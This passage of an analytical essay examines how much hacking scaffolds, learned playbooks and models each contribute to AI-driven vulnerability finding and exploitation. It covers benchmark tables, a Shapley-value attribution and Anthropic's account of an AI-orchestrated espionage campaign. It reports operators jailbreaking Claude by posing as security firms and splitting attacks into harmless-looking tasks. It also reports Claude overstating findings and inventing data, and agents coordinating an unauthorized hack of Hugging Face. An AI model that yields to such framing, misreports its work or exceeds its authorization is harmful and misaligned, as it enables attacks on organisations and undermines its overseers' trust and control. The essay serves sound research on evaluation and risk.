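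Microsoft also tested the model outside MDASH, in a light scaffold with a terminal. It scored 31.4% on CVEBench, a set of real web vulnerabilities, and zero in all three parts of ExploitGym. These scores could reflect the model's dependence on MDASH, its small size, or its training to refuse offensive tasks and be cautious with ambiguous requests. Microsoft did not publish a CyberGym score for the light scaffold, so nobody can calculate A(m) for this model, the one most likely to have a large A(m).

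Even a large value would be weak evidence about models in general, because a model trained for MDASH should do better in MDASH. It would show that a company that controls both the model and the scaffold can use training to keep the scaffold useful. Security companies that rent their models can't easily do this.

### Features that moved into coding agents

Transcript compression, or compaction, is the best-documented case of a feature moving out of hacking scaffolds. The original PentestGPT summarised its own transcripts, and general coding scaffolds later did the same. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, explains that models had not been trained on such summaries and tended to lose track of what they were doing on very long tasks.

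GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, was the first OpenAI model trained to work across several context windows. When a Codex session nears the context limit, the model condenses the history, a process called compaction, and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is finished. OpenAI has seen it work for more than 24 hours on one task and credits compaction with better results on long problems, including in cybersecurity.

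Summarising was once part of the hacking scaffold, but it is now built partly into a general product and partly into the model through training. Adding PentestGPT's old summariser to Codex today would probably make no difference because Codex already makes summaries, so that result would not show that summaries had become unnecessary.

Some of the design is still ordinary software with settings that people chose. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex by default starts compaction when its input reaches 90% of the limit and keeps up to 20,000 tokens of recent text along with the summary. PentestGPT v2 starts compaction at 40%.

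Memory and sub-agents are now also normal parts of general coding scaffolds. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.7 is better than its predecessor at keeping notes in files and using them in later sessions. PentestGPT v2 has a special database for much the same purpose.

Some general products now also include security work. OpenAI describes Codex Security as an integration with Codex that learns a project's threat model, or writes one if none exists, then looks for plausible vulnerabilities. Its cloud version has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March 2026. Codex Security also tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes fixes, so it covers several stages of Cloudflare's system. If OpenAI made these functions part of Codex's default behaviour, studies that use Codex as their generic agent would find a smaller A(m) even with the same model.

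### Playbooks that agents write

Wang and colleagues built EvoHunt to find out whether agents could write their own playbooks. It leaves the model and the coding agent unchanged and revises only the playbook, which starts out empty. Each round has three steps:

1. An audit agent searches a batch of open-source projects for vulnerabilities, once with the best playbook so far and once with a proposed revision.
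2. An evaluator compares the findings with published security advisories, which the audit agent can't see, and scores both playbooks.
3. EvoHunt keeps the playbook with the higher score, and a reviser edits it to address the failures.

The score is 0.7 C + 0.3 R, where C is whether the agent found the right flaw and R is how well it reproduced it. Each can be 0, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that identifies the flaw but can't reproduce it gets 0.7. A batch has up to ten new cases, plus some older ones so that a revision doesn't undo earlier lessons.

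The loop ran on 813 serious vulnerabilities published from 2023 to 2025. It produced one playbook of 1,616 lines for GPT-5.4 in Codex and another of 2,177 lines for GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, in OpenCode. Wang and colleagues then froze both playbooks and tested them on 371 vulnerabilities published between January and April 2026. They also gave the playbooks to two smaller Qwen models.

| Agent | Playbook | Target flaws found (of 371) | With a working exploit |
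|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | Empty | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | Its own | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | Empty | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | Its own | 42 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B in OpenCode | Empty | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B in OpenCode | From GPT-5.4 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B in OpenCode | From GLM-5.1 | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode | Empty | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode | From GPT-5.4 | 7 | 3 |
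| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode | From GLM-5.1 | 17 | 7 |
| Codex Security | None | 34 | 13 |

The share of cases in which GPT-5.4 produced a working exploit rose from 1.1% to 6.2%. The playbook seems to have helped mainly by making the agent better at judging its own findings. The share of its reports that qualified as serious vulnerabilities rose from 11% to 27%. Reviewers also checked samples of the qualifying findings that matched no advisory, and found five false alarms among 17 with the empty playbook and none among 25 with the learned one.

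GLM-5.1 gained much less from its playbook than GPT-5.4 did. For flaws found, the odds ratio was 1.2, compared with 4.0 for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.1 found six more flaws with the playbook, which could be chance, but its rise from 18 to 31 working exploits is stronger evidence of a gain. Both agents scored far below the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference between them. GLM-5.1's smaller gain fits the idea that an agent that already does well needs less outside procedure. But the comparison covers only two models, with different coding agents and playbooks, and the loop ran only once for each.

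GLM-5.1 beat Codex Security, a commercial product, even with an empty playbook, by 36 flaws to 34 and 18 exploits to 13. Its win with the playbook, which Wang and colleagues emphasise, is therefore not good evidence that the playbook helps.

Among the smaller models, GLM-5.1's playbook raised the share of flaws that Qwen3.6-27B found from 2.4% to 6.5%. Both Qwen models found more flaws with it than with GPT-5.4's playbook. GLM-5.1's playbook has repeated instructions to check every class of vulnerability and to keep looking after finding a flaw. GPT-5.4's has instructions to concentrate on three to six promising parts of a project, which takes more judgement. Weaker models apparently benefit more from explicit instructions. The playbook may not account for the whole gain, though, because each Qwen model also received a short extra file that the same kind of loop had tuned for it.

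GPT-5.4 also judged all the results, which could have introduced errors or bias. But EvoHunt has also found 28 confirmed vulnerabilities outside the test, in 18 open-source projects.

In an earlier Princeton study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder improved itself by revising its own prompts and workflow, without help from people or a stronger model. Its score on InterCode-CTF rose by more than 40%, from 58% to at least 81%, for less than $36 of computing.

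The largest gains came when the agent had several attempts at a task and needed only one success, while the baseline was its average success rate on one attempt. Part of the improvement therefore came from retries, but revising the prompt after each failure worked better than plain retries. Revising the workflow in advance also raised the success rate for a single attempt, though results varied a lot between revisions.

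### Learned playbooks and the bitter lesson

Wang and colleagues see their results as analogous to Sutton's bitter lesson, because the improvement came from learning and search instead of fixed expert rules. The two playbooks together took a month and about $1,400 in subscriptions to produce, which supports this reading, since a company could run the loop again for each new model and discard the old playbook.

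On the other hand, GPT-5.4 produced nearly six times as many working exploits with the playbook as without it, even though its weights were the same. Even at its highest reasoning setting, it did not follow a good procedure on its own. Dhakal and colleagues found that prompts with security advice did not help Codex on the XBOW challenges. Advice may help more when someone has tested it on hundreds of cases, or procedure may matter more in a large codebase than in a small web challenge.

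People also contributed more than the description of the loop suggests. Wang and colleagues call the prompts they wrote for its three agents "the only point at which human knowledge enters the system", which seems too strong. The evaluator used the advisories as its answer key, and these contain the work of the researchers and maintainers who found, confirmed and described the flaws. Wang and colleagues also chose the weights in the score by judgement. The Princeton agent similarly relied on a program to check whether its flags were correct. A company that wanted to run such a loop on its private code would first need a good record of past vulnerabilities.

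A further experiment could run the same agents with a playbook written by experts, such as Cloudflare's 450-line prompt, to test whether the learned playbook is better than a human one. Another could have GPT-5.4 write a playbook without any feedback, to test how much the advisories taught it. If that playbook worked as well as the one written with feedback, GPT-5.4 already had the necessary knowledge, and a later model might apply it without a playbook.

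EvoHunt doesn't yet show whether learned playbooks stay useful as models improve, because Wang and colleagues only passed them from stronger models to weaker ones. Giving GPT-5.4's playbook to a newer, stronger model would test this. The playbook might even make that model perform worse. In some of the existing tests, an agent found a flaw with the empty playbook but missed it with the learned one, probably because the playbook directed its attention elsewhere. A model that searches well by itself would find more flaws without a playbook, so a playbook could cause it to miss more.

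## How much of a result to credit to people and how much to the model

How much a scaffold seems to contribute depends on the model using it. GPT-5.4 produced 23 working exploits with its learned playbook and four without it, a difference of 19. GLM-5.1 produced 31 with its own playbook and 18 without it, a difference of 13. The 19 extra exploits therefore shouldn't be credited to GPT-5.4's playbook alone.

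There is no natural way to divide a single score between the scaffold and the model, because both are necessary for all of it. VulnBot, one of the older hacking scaffolds, solved 45% of the XBOW challenges with GPT-5. GPT-5 only produces text, so it would capture no flags without a scaffold, and VulnBot would capture none without a model. Researchers can measure how the score changes when they replace one scaffold or model with another. To do that for both at once, they need four scores, one for each pairing of two scaffolds with two models.

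### Two scaffolds with two models

The tests by Deng and colleagues contain such a set:

| XBOW challenges solved | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 15 points |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 points |
| Gain from switching to VulnBot | 12 points | 3 points | |

Going from PentestGPT with GPT-4o to VulnBot with GPT-5 adds 18 points. A team that changed the scaffold first would gain 12 points from the scaffold and then 6 from the model, so it would credit the scaffold with two-thirds of the improvement. A team that reached the same system by changing the model first would gain 15 points from the model and then only 3 from the scaffold, so it would credit the scaffold with a sixth.

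Statisticians call the source of this disagreement an interaction. Write m₀ and m₁ for the old and new models, and x₀ and x₁ for the two scaffolds. The interaction is

I = S(m₁, x₁) − S(m₁, x₀) − S(m₀, x₁) + S(m₀, x₀)

which here is 45 − 42 − 39 + 27 = −9. The two changes would add 27 points if their separate effects simply added up, but together they add only 18. A negative interaction means that the scaffold and the model act as substitutes, with each doing some of what the other would have done. This isn't just an effect of measuring in points, because VulnBot's advantage also falls as an odds ratio, from 1.73 with GPT-4o to 1.13 with GPT-5.

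Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint gain like this. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages each part's contribution over every possible order:

| Order of the changes | Credit to the scaffold | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold first | 12 | 6 |
| Model first | 3 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 10.5 |

We can get the same result by giving each part what it adds by itself plus half of the interaction. The scaffold then gets 12 − 4.5 = 7.5, and the model gets 15 − 4.5 = 10.5. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention that treats both parts alike and makes the credits add up to 18, but no experiment could show that half is the correct share.

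Small differences in the scores could also change these results. With two parts, the difference between their credits always equals the difference between the scores of the two mixed combinations, here 42 − 39. The conclusion that the model contributed more than the scaffold therefore depends on about three challenges. If each of the four scores typically varies by 2.5 points from run to run, the interaction varies by about 5, so even the measured interaction of −9 could partly be luck.

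The interaction differs for other pairs of scaffolds in the same tests. Replacing PentestGPT with PentestAgent adds 7 points with either model, an interaction of zero. Replacing AutoPT with PentestAgent adds 6 points with GPT-4o and 9 with GPT-5, an interaction of +3.

The same calculation on GOAD, the simulated Windows network, also gives zero:

| GOAD hosts compromised (of 5) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
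|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 0 | 1 |
| Cochise | 1 | 2 |

Changing the scaffold adds one host and so does changing the model, whichever is changed first, so each gets credit for one. Deng and colleagues attribute Cochise's lead to its built-in attacks for Windows domains, which they say better reasoning can't replace. The zero interaction between scaffold and model fits this explanation, since Cochise's lead did not shrink with GPT-5. But this support is weak, because one more host in any of the four scaffold-model combinations would change the interaction to +1 or −1.

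None of these figures measures human input. PentestGPT and VulnBot are both specialised scaffolds, so the 7.5 points come from replacing one team's design with another's. The starting score of 27% already reflects the work that went into PentestGPT. The 10.5 points credited to the model also reflect some human work, because engineers chose what to train GPT-5 on. Estimating what security specialists add would require a generic agent in the first row of the table.

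### The date and the baseline

VulnBot's contribution fell from 12 points with GPT-4o to 3 with GPT-5, although VulnBot itself did not change. Two papers that each tested it with only one of these models could report very different benefits and both be correct. A claim about how much a scaffold contributes should therefore include a date, or at least the name of the model.

A scaffold's contribution depends on the baseline it is compared with. With GPT-5, VulnBot scored 5 percentage points more than AutoPT and 4 points less than PentestAgent. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex solved 67% with the same model. If those tests are comparable, VulnBot's contribution relative to Codex is about −22 points.

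The credit due to the model also depends on what it is compared with. Singer and colleagues found that it mattered little which language model they put inside Incalmo, their toolkit for attacking networks. But having a language model at all probably made an enormous difference, since Caldera, an attack program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, largely failed when they tested it on ten networks.

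Incalmo also provides an example of a positive interaction. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on three of 40 networks with a plain shell and on 37 with the toolkit. If expert software with no model would have succeeded on none, the interaction is 37 − 3 − 0 + 0 = +34, and the Shapley value credits the model with 20 networks and the toolkit with 17. These credits are close mainly because the Shapley value splits the 34 equally between them. It would be more informative to report that neither could do much without the other.

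Budget is a third factor. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 scores 28.9% on CyberGym with a spending cap of $2, and 66.7% with 30 trials. A scaffold that spends more without this being reported can get credit for gains that came from extra attempts. The Shapley value can separate model, scaffold and budget by averaging over the six orders in which they can be added, but this takes eight scores instead of four, and hardly anyone publishes that many.

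The gain in score can also leave out much of what a scaffold contributes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated work on a leading model's scaffold, including its instructions, shell tool and handling of longer tasks. The score on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 points. But to solve 25% of the tasks, AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one used. Someone who pays for the tokens would probably care more about that saving than about the 10 points. Both scaffolds were AISI's own, so the comparison measures two weeks of improvement rather than the whole value of scaffolding.

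### Scaffolded results as forecasts

A result from a heavy scaffold overstates what the model could do alone. Sonnet 4 broke into 37 of 40 networks with such a scaffold, and anyone who heard only that figure would have badly overestimated what it could do with just a shell.

But such a result may still be a good guide to what later models can do. If a model succeeds with help from ordinary software, the task needs nothing beyond what the two can do together, and a later model may learn to do the software's part. We can then forecast that a later model will do alone what a scaffolded model does today, though we can't say when.

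Tests with and without the Incalmo toolkit offer a way to judge how much credit the toolkit deserves. In 2025 tests that Anthropic ran with Carnegie Mellon University, models with the toolkit at least partly compromised nine of ten networks. Anthropic stopped using it for Sonnet 4.5 because models had become more capable. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports tests in which models had only a shell on a standard penetration-testing machine. At least one model obtained a critical asset on four kinds of network, including a 30-machine network on which no earlier model had succeeded without help, but every model failed on five others.

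So the forecast had come true for at most four of nine networks. That count may slightly understate its accuracy, because one of the ten networks in the 2025 tests had been too hard for every model, even with the toolkit. If that network was among the five failures, there was no reason to expect success on it.

Sonnet 4.5 did not fully match Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo even on the simulated Equifax network, where it succeeded in two of five trials. In Anthropic's side-by-side comparison, Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo took data from all 48 databases, while the entry for Sonnet 4.5 lists "2+ database files". Both count as successes because the test requires only one critical asset. The announcement quoted in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that Sonnet 4.5 can steal all the personal data on this network, but it also limits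 the model's success to "a minority of the networks".

The forecast seems to work best where the toolkit supplied something that models were about to learn anyway, such as how to exploit the flaw behind the Equifax breach. Anthropic doesn't explain why the model failed on five networks, which would be the most useful thing to know. If it kept losing track of machines it had already captured, it lacked a skill quite different from knowledge of a famous flaw, and models might take longer to learn that skill.

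Newer models have made some progress on the same benchmark. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), two models attacked eight of the benchmark's scenarios, with a limit of 60 minutes per session and no defenders. Models completed attacks in at least two scenarios, including a company network of 30 machines. This would confirm the forecast for those networks if the agents had no comparable toolkit. A better test would rerun the five failures with a 2026 frontier model and a plain shell.

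Software engineering has a longer record, and the forecast often took more than one generation to come true there. AISI compared the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best model in the best available scaffold on SWE-bench. The better scaffold helped most in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, the newest model in the minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best scaffolded agent. The gap between the scaffolds narrowed in AISI's most recent tests, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, scores were approaching the maximum, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the new models.

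Results on CyberGym are also mixed. Opus 4.5 almost matched depthfirst's scaffolded score soon after depthfirst published it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber fell short of MDASH's May 2026 score later that year. A scaffolded score therefore seems more useful for predicting which tasks models will eventually do alone than when they will do so.

These forecasts matter for safety assessments. In its system card, Anthropic interprets the five failures as a critical gap in Sonnet 4.5's abilities that significantly reduces the risk of catastrophic harm. That is a fair conclusion about the model with a shell, but an attacker could also use a toolkit, and Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code. Some of its tools would need adapting to real networks, but testing the model without a toolkit still underestimates what a well-prepared attacker could do now.

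### What people do when the scaffold is thin

Even when an agent is little more than a model and a shell, someone still chooses the target, sets the goal and decides whether to believe the result. Comparisons of scaffolds don't measure this work, because the experimenters do it for every agent. On a benchmark, they choose the vulnerable systems in advance and write a program that checks whether the agent succeeded.

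*To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026) describes a hunt that included these jobs. McIntosh, who had tested AISLE's nano-analyzer under the name clearbluejar, gave Claude Code with Opus 4.8 an empty directory and a goal. In the logs, the first confirmed cause of a flaw in a Windows service comes 76 minutes after the first request. About an hour of that went into setting up the tools and environment. The agents then needed only 13 minutes of reading decompiled code (code reconstructed from the version that computers run). The hunt found two flaws that could give an attacker greater privileges, and Microsoft has since fixed both.

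The scaffold was a general coding agent that also did some of the checking, with a parent agent independently confirming a sub-agent's report. But the 76 minutes cover only the time up to a confirmation made by reading the code, before anyone had a working demonstration. McIntosh warns that reaching a flaw in a debugger is not enough, and concludes that the hunt left "some human still required".

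McIntosh also has more than 15 years of experience in vulnerability research and had built tools for it long before this hunt. That experience probably helped McIntosh choose a worthwhile goal and recognise a convincing answer, but we can't tell from a single hunt how much it helped. A beginner who typed the same goal might have found the same flaw in the same 76 minutes, or might have accepted a false alarm and stopped sooner.

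An experiment could give the same agent to beginners and experts, let each choose their own targets, and count the confirmed flaws. AISI ran a related study in biology, where non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those who had only the internet. That study varied the tool, but measuring the value of hacking expertise would require varying the person as well, which would give another two-by-two table.

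McIntosh later repeated the hunt with models that run on local computers. GLM found the flaw unaided, most of the others needed a hint, and most built a working demonstration. McIntosh already knew where the flaw was, so it is hard to judge how much the hints helped. Semgrep's tests with single functions suggest that even a small hint about location may account for most of a model's success.

Other researchers had independently found both of the flaws McIntosh discovered, so Microsoft would probably have learned of them without this hunt. If we judge McIntosh and Opus 4.8 as we judge a scaffold, against the nearest substitute, neither added much to Microsoft's knowledge, however impressive the work was.

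### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best public account of how attackers divided work between people and a model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state.

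The attackers built a custom framework around Claude Code. It divided each attack into small tasks for separate Claude agents, tracked progress across sessions and controlled when the attack moved to the next phase. The hacking tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs, and Anthropic says the custom development focused on connecting them to Claude. So this was a specialised scaffold, although most of the human work in it was integration rather than new attack methods.

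Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described the human role as "a few critical chokepoints" in remarks that Technology Magazine (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

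Two examples in Anthropic's account give a rough idea of the time involved:

| Part of the attack | Claude's work | Operators' work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Taking and sorting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At the midpoints of these ranges, the operators did about 4% of the work, measured by time, in the first example and 5% in the second. That is well below the 10–20% of effort that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. Neither figure seems to include the time spent building the framework, which may have been the largest human contribution. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own service, so it could easily have missed planning and analysis that the group did elsewhere.

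According to Anthropic, the attackers also had to validate every result Claude reported, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic says the need for this checking remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A reliable validator in the framework could have done some of the checking, so a better scaffold might have reduced the human share of the work even with the same model.

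The operators also had to persuade Claude to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies, described the attacks as defensive tests, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. McIntosh reports that local models needed more help than frontier models but "a lot less convincing". Getting a model to cooperate takes human effort, but that effort gets around safeguards rather than making up for a lack of skill.

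The report has no comparison run, so plain Claude Code might have done nearly as well with the same operators, or it might have lost track of 30 targets. The 80–90% figure measures a share of the work done, not how much worse the campaign would have gone without the framework or without Claude. A state-backed group can presumably break into companies without AI, so Claude's main contribution may have been to let a few people attack many targets at once.

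### Contribution, autonomy and responsibility

People who ask who deserves the credit may want to know whether the system acted by itself, or who should answer for what it did. Neither can be determined from a two-by-two table, which measures marginal contributions.

Autonomy concerns how much people intervene during a run. Incalmo was fully autonomous because nobody helped it once an attack had begun, although its toolkit contained a great deal of expert knowledge. The original PentestGPT needed a person to type in its commands, but in the tests by Singer and colleagues that person only entered what PentestGPT recommended. A system can therefore run alone while depending heavily on human design, and a person at the keyboard may contribute almost nothing to its score. Autonomy is useful for estimating how many attacks a small group could run at once, while a scaffold's marginal contribution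 is useful for deciding whether to pay for it.

Marginal contribution also gives odd results for human approval. If the espionage framework really waited for an operator before each attack, removing the operator would have stopped the campaign, so by that measure the operator deserves all the credit. But if someone else could have given the same approvals, replacing the operator would have changed nothing. An experiment would have to specify whether it is testing if approval was necessary, by removing the operator, or if it took special skill, by replacing the operator.

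Neither comparison is enough to assign responsibility. The operators chose whom to attack and knew that the attacks were real, and they deceived Claude about both. That makes them responsible even if they did only 5% of the work, and they would still be responsible if a later model reduced their share to 1%. People also decide to start the attacks in benchmarks. AISI points out that Mythos Preview carried out its multi-stage attacks when testers had "explicitly directed" it to and given it network access.

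Credit is harder to divide in an incident at OpenAI, where the agents went beyond what anyone had authorized. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days through an unauthorized message board. The people who ran the agents may not have contributed any steps to the attack, but they had built the agents and set them to work.
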